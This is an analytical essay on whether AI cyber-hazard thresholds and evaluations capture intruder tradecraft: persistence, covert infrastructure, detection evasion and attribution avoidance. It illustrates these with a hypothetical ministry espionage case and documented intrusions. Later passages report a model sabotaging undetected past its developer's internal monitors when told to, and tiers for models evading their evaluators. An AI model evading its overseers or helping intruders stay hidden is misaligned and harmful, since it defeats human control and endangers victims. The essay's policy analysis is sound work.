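# Persistence, covert infrastructure and attribution avoidance in definitions of AI cyber hazard

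## What a long intrusion involves and what a puzzle task leaves out

A computer intrusion is an outsider's entry into a network without the owner's permission. Some intrusions last minutes, but others, especially those for espionage, last months or years and require more than the ability to break in. The intruders have to keep their access and control it remotely, through machines not linked to them, without being noticed. If they are noticed, they would still prefer that the victim not learn who they are. Security specialists call these skills tradecraft, a term borrowed from spying.

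AI developers now test their models before release to see how much they could help with cyberattacks, which has made tradecraft a question for AI policy. Most of these tests are puzzles with a hidden answer. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, a Google DeepMind paper, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) describe the puzzle format as the most common way to test a language model's offensive ability and complain that current evaluations often overlook evasion and persistence. How much these tests miss depends on what a long intrusion involves.

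### The attack chain

Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin (2011), three analysts at the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin, set out the usual model of an intrusion in *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*. They divide an intrusion into seven stages, which they call a kill chain and AI testers tend to call the attack chain. To illustrate these stages, suppose that a team working for a foreign intelligence service wants access to a trade ministry's negotiating papers for the whole of a negotiation, about eight months.

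In *reconnaissance*, the team reads conference programmes and staff pages and chooses a dozen officials as targets. In *weaponisation*, it combines an exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) and a remote access trojan (a program that lets an outsider control the machine) in one file. In *delivery*, it emails the officials the file, disguised as a conference agenda. *Exploitation* happens when an official opens the file and the flaw lets the team's code run. This step takes seconds, although the preparation may have taken weeks.

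In the *installation* stage, the team puts a backdoor on the official's computer so that it can get back in later. The computer then contacts a server that the team controls. The team uses this channel, called *command and control* (C2), to send instructions and receive data. Once this channel is in place, the team can begin the seventh stage, *actions on objectives*. It moves from the first computer towards the document archive, collects the papers, encrypts them and sends them out. These last three stages take up nearly all of the eight months.

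Hutchins and colleagues drew up the chain for defenders, who need to break only one link. They mainly argue that an attacker who keeps coming back cannot practically rebuild everything each time, so a defender can learn to recognise whatever the attacker reuses. In their example, Lockheed Martin's incident team found an email with a malicious PDF, addressed to five people, on 3 March 2009. Another came a day later. The third attempt, on 23 March, used a PowerPoint file and a zero-day exploit, meaning one for a flaw that neither the vendor nor any defender yet knew about. This is close to the most advanced way to break in, but the attempt failed because the defenders were already looking for things the attackers had reused. These were the backdoor, the control server, and the internet address from which the attackers had logged in to their webmail on the second attempt.

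This is a single case reported by the successful defenders, so we can't infer from it how often reuse gives an intruder away. But it shows that an intruder can have one of the two kinds of skill without the other, since a test that scored only the exploit would have given the March 2009 attackers full marks.

### ATT&CK

The chain has a single stage for everything an intruder does once the channel is open, and none for hiding. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, keeps a much more detailed catalogue called ATT&CK. Strom, Applebaum and colleagues (2018) describe it in *MITRE ATT&CK* as a knowledge base of adversary behaviour based on real-world observations. Its two main levels are tactics and techniques. A tactic is the reason for an action, such as keeping a foothold, and a technique is a way to achieve that aim, such as tampering with an account so that it keeps working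 for the intruder. The October 2026 version has 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques for attacks on organisations' networks, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026).

The tactics, unlike the stages of the chain, have no fixed order. O'Reilly's *The Adversary's Modus Operandi* explains that the sequence changes with the target and the attacker's skills and resources. The ministry team might hide its activity first and secure lasting access later, or return to reconnaissance in month five because the papers have moved to another department.

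Two parts of the catalogue matter most for tradecraft, and the first is hiding. Until this year MITRE had a single tactic for it, Defense Evasion. Version 19 split that tactic into Stealth and Defense Impairment, according to the April edition of MITRE's *Updates* (2026). Stealth covers techniques for blending in while the defender's tools keep working, and Defense Impairment covers interference with the tools themselves. If the ministry team sends papers out during office hours, among ordinary traffic, it is using Stealth. Switching off the logs on the archive server is Defense Impairment, which is riskier because defenders may notice that the logs have stopped.

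The other relevant tactic in MITRE ATT&CK is Resource Development, which covers what an attacker buys, builds or steals to support an operation, including servers, domains, email accounts and false personas with a plausible history. MITRE notes that renting a virtual server can make it difficult to physically trace an operation back to whoever ran it. ATT&CK has no separate tactic for attribution avoidance, which instead appears in remarks like this one.

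### Four skills that can fail separately

Neither scheme closely matches the skills a long operation requires, so it helps to divide tradecraft into four parts, according to what the intruder loses when something goes wrong.

MITRE defines persistence as keeping access to a victim's systems through restarts, changed credentials and other interruptions that would otherwise cut it off. The ministry's computers restart every week, its officials change their passwords, and in month four the IT department replaces every laptop on one floor. If the team's only backdoor was on one of those laptops, the team loses its access and the operation ends that afternoon. This happens even though nobody has noticed the intrusion, the control server is still running, and nobody has identified who was behind the theft.

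Covert infrastructure means the servers, domains, relays, accounts and false personas that an operation uses while hiding who runs them. Suppose the hosting company closes the team's server because the fictitious customer's payment bounced. The backdoor is still in place at the ministry and survives every restart, and the team's secrecy is intact. But the team can't use the backdoor, because it still tries to connect to the closed server.

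Operational security means not leaking information that exposes an operation, its plans or its operators. Detection evasion is narrower and means keeping the defender's monitoring from noticing the intrusion. They belong together because in both the intruders are trying not to give themselves away. If a tired operator copies forty thousand files at once one night and an analyst at the ministry sees the spike, the ministry knows it has an intruder. But it may still miss the second backdoor, trace the intrusion no further than the nearest relay, and not know whom the intruder works for.

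Attribution avoidance is keeping others from working out who did it. Attribution can stop at a machine, go on to the operator at the keyboard, or reach the organisation that sponsored the work, and it doesn't always climb in that order. The ministry might never detect the intrusion at all, yet find at the negotiating table that the other delegation knows its fallback position to the decimal point. It draws its conclusion about the sponsor while the backdoor, the servers and the disguise all hold. (The conclusion could be wrong. An informant would explain it just as well.)

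In practice the parts depend on each other. A server rented under a false name both carries the team's instructions and hides the team, and investigators often start from a mistake in operational security. Hutchins and colleagues call attribution a possible "side product" of linking one intrusion to the next. Rodriguez and colleagues group discovery evasion and attribution evasion into a single cluster of skills, which they label operational security. The distinction is still useful when judging a test, because a model that gets a program past a malware scanner in an hour has not shown whether an investigator could trace the server's rental a year later.

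### How the tests work

Two terms connect the tests with policy. Uplift is how much more an actor can do with an AI model than with the tools available without it. Testers can measure it directly, by giving the same task to people with and without the model, or infer it from what the model can do alone. A capability threshold is a written level of ability at which a developer or a law requires extra safeguards. The wording varies between developers, and test scores supply much of the evidence on whether a model has reached a threshold.

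A capture-the-flag task, or CTF, is a bounded security puzzle solved by finding a hidden string, the flag. The format comes from human competitions and classrooms. The tester gives the model a goal, a description of the environment and a way to type commands, and the model probes until it finds the string or runs out of turns. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a typical suite of 50 such tasks, which the company used to test Beam, its first open-weight model. For each task, Beam could run up to 1,000 commands in a fresh sandbox with no outside connection. A task counted as solved only if Beam produced the exact flag. Beam solved 9 of the 14 easy tasks and about half of the 21 medium ones, and it failed the single expert task.

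Other developers use the same measure with different rules. Rodriguez and colleagues allowed Gemini 2.0 Flash 30 commands per task, and it solved 11 of 50. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (2025) reports the fraction of forty public challenges that the model solved in a single response. The three percentages are not comparable, but each is a share of flags found. In *OCCULT*, a MITRE paper, Kouremetis, Dotter and colleagues (2025) object that this scoring is "all-or-nothing" and that the format comes from educational exercises.

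Their alternative includes a cyber range, which is a simulated network in which a tester can run and score a multi-step attack. The model typically starts with a foothold on one machine and must move through others to reach an objective, such as a database. The tester can record only whether the model reached the objective, or give credit for each step, which distinguishes a model that got two thirds of the way from one that never left the first machine. Some ranges also have an active defender, a person or system that monitors the test and can respond. A range without a defender is really a larger puzzle. Some puzzle tasks also resemble ranges. Ten of Reflection AI's 50 tasks are long, multi-stage scenarios, though each still has only one flag.

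Working for hours against an opponent who adapts can expose failures that a puzzle is unlikely to reveal. During 2025 Anthropic entered its Claude models in both puzzle contests and live ones. In PicoCTF, a puzzle contest aimed at high-school students, Claude solved 32 of 41 challenges and finished in the top 3 per cent. It solved none in PlaidCTF, a much harder puzzle contest, so puzzles are not necessarily easier than live contests. In a collegiate defence contest, Claude had to protect a network for 16 hours against human attackers who adapted as they went, and it came sixth of nine teams. Part of the trouble was sustaining the work for so long. Claude's working memory filled up, so it had to write itself summaries to continue, and in an eight-hour qualifier it eventually drifted into "quasi-philosophical rumination". Claude was defending, not attacking, and those models are now old, so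 the placings are poor evidence of what an AI intruder could do today.

### What the puzzle takes away

Set beside the ministry theft, a CTF lacks five things, some of which testers can put back at a price.

First, a puzzle task leaves out the passage of time. The sandbox starts fresh and no longer matters once the task ends. No official changes a password and nobody replaces the laptops partway through, so a solver has no reason to make its access last. Reflection AI acknowledges that its suite does not test persistence.

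A puzzle task also usually has no defender who reacts. The target keeps the same flaw in the same place, however long the solver takes. The ministry's analyst, by contrast, could respond to the spike by blocking the relay, quietly watching it, or leaving forged papers in the archive for the team to steal.

A model therefore loses no marks for being noticed. Under Reflection AI's rules, it could enter 999 clumsy commands and still earn full marks if the thousandth worked. At the ministry, a handful of such commands might have raised the alarm. Some suites include evasion puzzles, in which the solver has to get past a detection tool. On the operational-security cluster in Rodriguez and colleagues' set, Gemini 2.0 Flash succeeded 40 per cent of the time, against 6.25 per cent for exploiting vulnerabilities. The higher rate is less alarming given their guess at the reason, that these tasks depended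 less on long runs of perfect syntax. Even in a good evasion puzzle, being detected means failing only one task, whereas the ministry team could lose the backdoor, the server and every later month of documents.

The tester also supplies the attacking machine, the tools and often the target's address, and the sandbox is sealed off from the internet. The solver doesn't have to set up infrastructure by renting servers and registering domains, or keep posing as a legitimate customer to a suspicious hosting company. Apart from writing exploits and malware, the task involves almost nothing in MITRE's Resource Development tactic.

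A CTF task ends when the solver finds the flag, and there is no investigator who might try to identify the solver afterwards. The ministry team, holding its first batch of papers, still has to get them out, come back next week for the new drafts, and face the consequences of whatever investigators find after the negotiation is over.

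## How written hazard definitions treat tradecraft

The gaps in puzzle tests matter for policy only if developers and lawmakers want their thresholds to cover the skills that puzzles leave out. OpenAI is a good case to check because it has published its thresholds, its account of how a cyberattack could cause severe harm, the skills it thinks such an attack needs, and the test it uses for each skill. A reader can look for tradecraft at each of these steps and see where it is left out.

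### The High and Critical levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets the company's rules for models that could cause severe harm, which it defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It has two capability thresholds for cybersecurity. Models at the High level need safeguards before release, and models at the Critical level also need them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release them.

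Under OpenAI's definition, a model reaches High if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". One way to do so is to automate whole attacks, end to end, on targets that are "reasonably hardened". The other is to automate the work of finding and exploiting flaws that would be useful in a real operation. A model reaches Critical if, with suitable tools and no human help, it can find flaws in many hardened critical systems and build working zero-day exploits for them. It also reaches Critical if it can invent and carry out "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" given only a general goal.

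Neither level names any of the four parts of tradecraft, but the end-to-end routes imply persistence, a working control channel and some ability to avoid detection. An operation against the trade ministry is hardly end-to-end if the team can't get back in after the IT department replaces the laptops, and a "reasonably hardened" target presumably has someone monitoring it. The routes don't imply attribution avoidance, because a model could carry out the whole theft, leave clear evidence that the foreign service was behind it, and still satisfy the wording.

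The vulnerability routes require no tradecraft, and since either route is enough, a model can reach High or Critical purely by being good at breaking into systems. It is much less clear that skill at maintaining access would be enough on its own. Suppose a model can't find a single new flaw, but its advice lets a mediocre team last eight months inside the ministry instead of eight days. That model has removed a bottleneck without automating anything. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, objects more generally that the High threshold requires automation, although models might give human attackers a massive boost before they automate anything. The objection is slightly too strong, because OpenAI introduces its two routes with the word "including", which leaves room for others, though it hasn't described any.

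The framework also explains what harm each level could lead to. For High, OpenAI worries mainly about volume, since attackers could automate existing kinds of attack and launch far more of them. An intrusion that goes unnoticed in one ministry for eight months is still only one attack. For Critical, OpenAI lists "novel methods of command-and-control" among the most serious threats because it considers them scarce and hard to predict. This is the only reference to command-and-control in either entry, and it appears in the explanation, not in the conditions a model has to meet. Because it is limited to novel methods, it wouldn't cover the ministry team's server, which could be entirely ordinary.

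Elsewhere in the same framework, OpenAI does include concealment in a definition. The framework lists research categories, which are risks that OpenAI studies but does not yet track with thresholds. One is help towards a nuclear threat "while remaining undetected". Another, long-range autonomy, is the ability to carry out a long sequence of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction. This is the closest the framework comes to covering how an intrusion is sustained. OpenAI reported in February 2026 that it still had no robust tests for long-range autonomy.

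OpenAI may have omitted tradecraft partly because it wants thresholds it can measure. It tracks a category of risk only if it can build or adopt tests that closely follow the potential for harm. This rule applies to cybersecurity as a whole, so it doesn't exclude tradecraft, but it favours wording that testers can turn into a score.

OpenAI included stealth in its account of High for a time. *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025), a December blog post, described the level as covering models that can either break remotely into well-defended systems with zero-day exploits they have built themselves, or give meaningful help with "complex, stealthy" intrusions into companies or industrial sites. This is broader than the framework because it mentions stealth explicitly and requires only that the model assist, so a model advising a mediocre team might qualify. However,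 the post did not amend the framework, and OpenAI went back to the formal wording two months later. Even the post's evidence of rapid progress was a rise in CTF scores, from 27 per cent for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76 per cent for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November.

### The legal definitions

OpenAI explains in a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, how it complies with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The definitions in it are OpenAI's renderings of those texts. A regulator would use the originals, but the renderings are evidence of what a developer thinks the texts require.

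The document covers risks of severe harm, including any risk that a model will contribute materially to over 50 deaths, or to $1 billion in property losses, in a single incident. This threshold is far lower than the one in the Preparedness Framework, and it applies whatever methods the attacker uses. But the single-incident condition fits a blackout better than a slow theft. Stealing the ministry's papers would cause no deaths, and it's unclear whether a bad trade deal counts as a property loss.

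OpenAI describes the cyber-offence risk as enabling "large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks", either by making it much easier for attackers to start or by making their operations much more damaging. It gives four examples: automated vulnerability discovery, exploit generation, operational use and attack scaling. The first two are about breaking in and the last is about volume. "Operational use" could cover everything the ministry team does after an official opens the file, but the phrase doesn't specify any of those activities.

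The document then sorts models into three tiers of cyber capability. Tier 2 closely follows High and Tier 3 closely follows Critical, but OpenAI adds examples missing from the older framework. The Tier 2 examples include "long-running stealthy or short-running aggressive" campaigns, and operations consistent enough to "scale damage or avoid discovery". The Tier 3 examples include sustained operations without human intervention, and adaptation to hardened defences. Persistence and stealth are now explicit, although the "or" in each Tier 2 phrase makes stealth optional.

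An odder example is "operational security guidance extending campaign longevity", which OpenAI puts in Tier 1, the lowest, with publicly documented exploits and generic questions about method. This is almost exactly what the adviser gives the mediocre team. A low tier makes sense if the model only repeats what any manual contains, but Tier 1 also covers "material technical assistance to active cyber operations" that use known methods, so the guidance could be quite useful and still be in Tier 1. In effect, OpenAI gives stealth more weight when the model runs the campaign than when it teaches people to run one.

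The tiers for a different risk, loss of control, are much more explicit about hiding. A Tier 2 model can reliably evade detection by its evaluators. A Tier 3 model can avoid detection while carrying out detailed plans, and can acquire resources despite active countermeasures. These abilities resemble an intruder's tradecraft, except that the model is hiding from its own developer rather than from a victim.

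The table compares these texts by the four parts of tradecraft. "Implied" means that a model could hardly meet the wording without the skill.

| Text | Persistence | Covert infrastructure | Operational security and detection evasion | Attribution avoidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High and Critical, vulnerability routes | Omitted | Omitted | Omitted | Omitted |
| High and Critical, end-to-end routes | Implied | Implied | Implied | Omitted |
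| December 2025 gloss on High, intrusion route | Implied | Implied | Stated | Omitted |
| Tier 2 examples, stealthy campaigns | Stated | Implied | Stated | Omitted |
| Tier 3 examples | Stated | Implied | Implied | Omitted |
| Cyber-offence risk, as OpenAI renders it | Perhaps in "operational use" | Perhaps in "operational use" | Perhaps in "operational use" | Omitted |
| Deaths and property test, as OpenAI renders it | Omitted | Omitted | Omitted | Omitted |

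### From campaigns to a web-exploitation test

A system card is the report that a developer publishes with a new model, describing its tests and safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (February 2026) accompanied a model that writes and runs code. In its threat model, an account of who might cause severe harm and how, OpenAI describes the operations that concern it as "sustained, campaign-driven activities". They are persistent and coordinated, and they often rely on "custom infrastructure, bespoke tooling, and adaptive tradecraft". AI could help by reducing the people, time or money that attackers need to plan, execute or sustain them. OpenAI contrasts these operations with ordinary crime such as phishing and opportunistic ransomware, and concludes that the risk is best judged by whole campaigns rather than single actions. The ministry theft fits the description very well, though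 the description mentions only persistence and infrastructure explicitly, not attribution avoidance.

OpenAI then looked at past cyber incidents that caused severe harm and found that each had required attackers to discover advanced exploits, automate an attack from end to end, and operate consistently. Operating consistently allowed them to scale the damage "and/or avoid discovery". This list drops infrastructure and includes persistence only implicitly, as part of an end-to-end attack. Avoiding discovery is now just one of two possible benefits of consistency. OpenAI doesn't name the incidents, so outsiders can't check whether consistency kept those attackers hidden. The finding is also in tension with the threshold, under which automated vulnerability discovery alone is enough for High.

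OpenAI then assigned a test to each skill. It used professional-level CTFs as a proxy for exploit discovery, a cyber range it built itself for end-to-end attack, and CVE-Bench for consistency. CVE-Bench is a public set of 40 tasks in which a model has to find and exploit real vulnerabilities in sandboxed web applications. OpenAI ran 34 of the 40 because it had trouble getting the others to work on its systems. It gave the model only a general description of the goal and no source code, so the model had to probe each application from outside.

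The model tried each task three times, and its score was the share of tries that succeeded (pass@1 over three rollouts). This is stricter than the scoring on the other two tests, where one success was enough in twelve tries at a CTF or sixteen on the range.

This score can reasonably be connected with staying hidden. If the ministry's website raises an alert after twenty failed break-ins from the same source, a team that needs fifty tries will trigger it, but a team that succeeds on its first try will not. OpenAI similarly explains that consistency may help a model evade detectors that look for attempts at scale.

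However, the score counts only whether a try succeeded, so, as in a CTF, a model loses no marks for noise within a try. OpenAI observes that such tasks involve running many commands over a long period. The test therefore doesn't measure even the kind of noise the argument depends on.

It also covers only the break-in and, like a CTF, ends before persistent access would be useful. OpenAI's experts considered the vulnerabilities relatively straightforward.

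Consistency may make an intruder easier to catch, just as reuse made it easier for Lockheed Martin to stop attackers in March 2009. A model that solves every task in the same way could leave the same traces each time. CVE-Bench cannot distinguish that model from one that succeeds as often while varying its methods.

On CVE-Bench, GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90 per cent and its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex, scored 87, a difference of about three successful attempts out of 102. OpenAI had decided that the older model lacked the operational consistency required for High. It probably didn't base this decision on CVE-Bench alone, since its safety advisers also weigh other evidence and the newer model did far better on the cyber range. The difference in CVE-Bench scores doesn't show which model a defender would find harder to catch.

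### What passing the tests means

OpenAI is open about most of these limits. It writes that CTFs test only "pre-scripted attack paths and isolated technical skills". They don't measure whether a model can design and run a realistic campaign, and among the missing elements OpenAI lists personas, "behavioral cover" and adaptation to an adversary. It sums up what is missing as the abilities that turn single exploits into "scalable, resilient cyber operations". Its cyber range is more realistic but had no hardened target with the kind of monitoring that could disrupt a model once somebody noticed it. (The model also failed the range's hardest scenarios on detection evasion and network infrastructure.)

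For these reasons, OpenAI treats excelling on all three tests as "necessary but not sufficient" for High, and it doesn't specify what would be sufficient. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to reach the pass mark on every test. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model belonged at High but couldn't rule this out, so as a precaution it treated the model as High. It trained the model to refuse harmful requests, monitored conversations, tracked suspicious accounts and required heavy users of the riskier functions to verify their identity.

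The gap between CVE-Bench and tradecraft skill did not delay any safeguards, which is a strong reply to the objection that the benchmark is a poor proxy. A faithful test of tradecraft might well have delayed them, because a model that couldn't get through the evasion scenario would probably have failed the test, giving OpenAI a reason to rate it below High.

But the precaution depends on the model being good at breaking in. The adviser to the mediocre team would do badly on CTFs and CVE-Bench, so it would miss a necessary condition and OpenAI would have grounds to rule out High. According to OpenAI's governance framework, some of its tests can help show that a model is below a threshold, though a pass can't show that it has reached one, but no test can rule out a skill that it doesn't measure. OpenAI also uses expert testing and outside evaluations before it decides, and these might catch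 such a model. Such a model may also be unlikely, because OpenAI's recent models have improved much faster at exploitation than at evasion.

### Which requests the safeguards cover

The safeguards mostly work on requests and responses, which OpenAI sorts into three groups in the February card. OpenAI disallows "harmful actions", which are requests for help with unauthorised or destructive activity on other people's systems. These include executable malware, credential theft, data exfiltration (getting data out of a victim's network), destructive actions and chained exploitation. "High-risk dual use" covers work that both attackers and legitimate security testers do, such as complex exploitation, large-scale scanning and the use of offensive toolkits against hardened systems. OpenAI restricts this according to how much it trusts the user. "Low-risk dual use" is legitimate or educational help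 that could plausibly support an attack, and the model provides it in full.

This scheme has no heading for tradecraft, so each of the ministry team's requests has to be classified separately. The backdoor is executable malware and sending the papers out is exfiltration, so both are harmful actions, as is stealing passwords in order to return later. Detection evasion seems to be high-risk dual use, at least for someone testing a system with permission, because OpenAI lists it among the purposes for which vetted users can get access. A control channel could fall into either category, because it might be part of a tester's toolkit or part of the malware on an official's computer.

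Other requests match none of the examples. The team wants to rent a server through a fictitious company, register respectable-looking domains, give its invented customer a plausible history and avoid leaving clues to its nationality. None of this involves an exploit, malware or stolen data. Some of it might count as low-risk dual use. Some might not look like cybersecurity at all, and the first classifier in OpenAI's monitoring system passes on only cyber-related content for closer review. The taxonomy therefore covers covert infrastructure and attribution avoidance less than any other part of tradecraft.

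OpenAI could still catch such requests if the rest of the conversation revealed their purpose. Its definition of harmful actions includes help that enables an unauthorised intrusion, and its rules forbid cyber activity that "obscures malicious intent". But a team that is careful to avoid attribution is unlikely to explain what the server is for.

OpenAI recognises a general form of this problem, which it calls mosaic decomposition and describes as under-studied. A user splits a campaign into many small steps that each look low-risk. OpenAI's partial remedy is to add up each account's risk over time, so that a pattern can count against a user even when no single request would. This is closer to judging the campaign as a whole, but it works only if some of the steps raise a flag, and it works less well if the user spreads them over several accounts.

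### How Astra reached Critical

On 7 August 2026, six months after GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the next level up, Critical, for Astra, a model it had not yet released. On 1 September, OpenAI stated in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra met the Critical threshold and designated it Critical, making it the first model to reach that level.

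The evidence was about finding and exploiting flaws. Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench. This test gives a model known flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and measures how far it gets towards a working exploit. OpenAI suspected that some of the flaws were in Astra's training data, so it built a second set from 20 flaws made public more recently. Astra did much better on these than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two zero-days in the process.

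OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also describes how OpenAI's experts set Astra to attack a hardened browser and a hardened operating system in a laboratory. They supervised it for safety but gave it no ideas. Astra broke out of the browser's sandbox after 29 hours. The experts then noticed that this version of the browser lacked some of the usual protections, and Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. Starting from an ordinary user's account, Astra took control of the operating system within 12 hours.

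This is strong evidence for the zero-day route to Critical, and OpenAI's plain-language summary of the designation follows that route. According to the summary, Astra can find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. "Many" may slightly overstate the evidence, since OpenAI's experts reported on one browser and one operating system. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation by the security company Irregular, also reports zero-days in databases and mobile phones, but no successful attacks on fully hardened targets.

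Stealth played no visible part in the decision to move Astra from High to Critical. The browser and the operating system had no defender for Astra to hide from. The six automated benchmarks in the system card measure exploit development, vulnerability discovery and reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code). OpenAI had also retired its CTF set and CVE-Bench because models now scored too well for the results to be informative. CVE-Bench had been the only proxy for "avoid discovery", and none of the six benchmarks replaced it as one. Irregular did test evasion, but Astra's success rate was essentially the same as its predecessor's, so evasion can't explain the change in classification.

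OpenAI's threat model still includes tradecraft. For each worst-case scenario, such as a major intrusion into the international financial system, OpenAI asks whether Astra reduces the effort needed to discover vulnerabilities, develop exploits, chain steps together and "sustain an intrusion". The benchmarks cover vulnerability discovery and exploit development well, and Irregular's long multi-stage scenarios are relevant to chaining steps together. The system card's cyber tests include no score for sustaining an intrusion.

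OpenAI closely examined one kind of hiding. Its *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra, when told to, can sometimes carry out sabotage undetected by the company's internal monitors. The developer is the one being deceived, as in the loss-of-control tiers. This finding was not among OpenAI's reasons for the Critical designation, and it wouldn't show whether Astra could get past the ministry's analyst.

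As with High, the omission caused no delay, because the zero-day route was enough. OpenAI held back parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened its protections, and it limited access to the most advanced cyber functions. The added restrictions reflect the evidence that prompted them. OpenAI gives two examples of dual-use cyber work that is restricted for users outside its vetted programme, large-scale vulnerability research and chained exploit development.

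The definitions may change. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, announced a revision of the Preparedness Framework, which Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) described as already in progress. OpenAI's stated aims are to combine its monitoring, alignment and security measures across training and deployment and keep up with what future models can do. It did not mention intruders' tradecraft. Two weeks after the announcement, OpenAI still judged Astra by the two Critical conditions of April 2025.

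OpenAI has since given the same rating to GPT-6 Cyber, a model for vetted security researchers. NDTV's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber With 'Critical' Cybersecurity Rating* lists among its achievements finding 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox and producing working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel. The Insider's Russian-language report, *OpenAI выпустила ИИ-модель для кибербезопасности GPT-6 Cyber*, cites only the zero-day condition to explain the rating.

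## Persistence: keeping access for months

A zero-day exploit like those that led to Astra's Critical rating gets an intruder into a system but does little to keep them there. If the vendor patches the flaw a week later, an intruder with no other way in is locked out. Investigators have documented in some detail how human teams avoid this. There is less evidence about AI assistance, but an espionage case in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) shows a group automating part of the work.

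### What persistence means

MITRE's definition of persistence covers "any access, action, or configuration changes" that preserve a foothold. It sets no duration, and many of the techniques MITRE lists are single steps, such as creating an account. A definition of hazard needs a duration, because an intruder who creates an account today may have lost access by month eight. For that purpose, intruders have persistence over a period if they can keep returning to the systems they need until the period ends, despite any restarts, replacements and clean-ups.

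Persistence differs from dwell time, which runs from an intruder's first access to their discovery. If the trade ministry finds one backdoor in month four but misses another, dwell time ends while the team still has access. Dwell time can also continue after persistence has ended, for example when new laptops lock the team out but nobody finds the old traces until later.

An intruder may not need a backdoor to persist, though people also confuse the two. Volt Typhoon, a hacking group that the American government attributes to the Chinese state, mostly signs in to real accounts with stolen passwords. According to guidance from the Australian Cyber Security Centre, the group does not rely on malware to maintain access. If Volt Typhoon were in the trade ministry's network, a search for malicious programs might find nothing.

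An AI agent that can work for a long time doesn't necessarily have persistence either. Anthropic describes a Chinese-speaking group, which it calls GTG-10007, whose agents saved target lists, stolen credentials and instructions so that each session could resume the campaign. A victim could still have shut the attackers out by changing the passwords. Conversely, an intruder can have persistence while doing nothing for months.

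Repeated attempts to gain access don't count as persistence either, except in the everyday sense of the word. GTG-50020, a Russian-speaking criminal in the same report, tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model, but all of them failed, so there was no access to keep. Persistence is harder to distinguish from a new intrusion when a group keeps returning to the same victim. A group that steals new passwords from a network while its old ones still work is maintaining its access, but if it breaks back in after the defender has removed every foothold, that is a new intrusion.

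### How human teams stay in

Volt Typhoon's intrusions are the longest in this section. On 7 February 2024, the American cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI, the National Security Agency and other partners published an advisory on the group, *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure*. It reports indications that the group had kept footholds in some victims' networks for at least five years. The victims were mainly communications, energy, transport and water organisations. The agencies concluded with high confidence that the group was preparing to disrupt these services in a future crisis, because its behaviour didn't fit ordinary espionage.

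The group stayed hidden partly through restraint. Once it had working accounts, it did very little except learn about the network, and CISA suspects that it sometimes didn't use stolen credentials outside office hours to avoid triggering an alert. Its mission made this restraint fairly easy, because intruders waiting for a war don't need to take much data in the meantime. The ministry team, however, has to send out new drafts every week, so the group's five years is probably a poor guide to how long that team could stay hidden.

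Even a team that mostly waits has to keep up with changes in the network, such as expired passwords and departing administrators. Volt Typhoon therefore went back for the database that holds a whole organisation's login details, twice within nine months at one victim. At another, over four years, it probably copied the database from three of the servers that check logins. CISA interprets these return visits as a way to make sure the group still had valid accounts, but each visit also gave the defender another chance to notice.

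Another group of intrusions shows what a team can do once a defender notices it. *Another BRICKSTORM* (Yoder, Wolfram and colleagues, 2025), published on 24 September, describes intrusions that Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, had been investigating since March. They were mainly at American law firms, technology companies and business-service providers. BRICKSTORM is a backdoor that suspected Chinese groups install on network appliances and on the servers that manage virtual machines. These devices often can't run the monitoring software that protects ordinary computers, and many organisations don't keep a full list of them.

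The intruders usually worked through one infected appliance and kept two or more others as backups. In one case, after the victim had begun to investigate, they installed another copy of BRICKSTORM on an internal server and set it to stay silent until a date months away. Until then, an investigator looking for machines in contact with an unfamiliar server would have seen nothing unusual from it, and by the time it became active, the victim might have considered the clean-up finished.

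Yoder and colleagues take this as evidence that the intruders were monitoring their victim and could adapt quickly. Adapting in this way required judgements that aren't needed to write a backdoor that survives a restart. The intruders must have at least suspected that somebody was looking for them, and they had to choose a server the investigators might overlook and guess how long the investigation would last.

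### How long intrusions last

The BRICKSTORM intruders went undetected for an average of 393 days. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports a median dwell time of 14 days across the intrusions that Mandiant investigated in 2025, up from 11 the year before. The median was 122 days both for espionage and for cases involving North Korean IT workers, who typically get hired under false identities and so receive their access from the victim.

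The global median dwell time is a poor measure of how long an intruder can hide, because many intruders want the victim to find out. If a ransomware gang demands payment five days after breaking in, its dwell time is five days, even if it could have stayed hidden for longer. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) notes that the attackers themselves informed the victim in 14 per cent of all cases and 44 per cent of ransomware cases.

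The rise in the median from 11 to 14 days doesn't show that intruders have become better at hiding. Kutscher, head of Mandiant's consulting business, attributes it to growing sophistication, especially in evading defences. The report points to the number of espionage and North Korean cases. That alone could explain the rise, since espionage groups' share of the groups Mandiant observed doubled from 8 to 16 per cent. If more cases are of a kind that lasts for months, the median can go up even though no group has improved.

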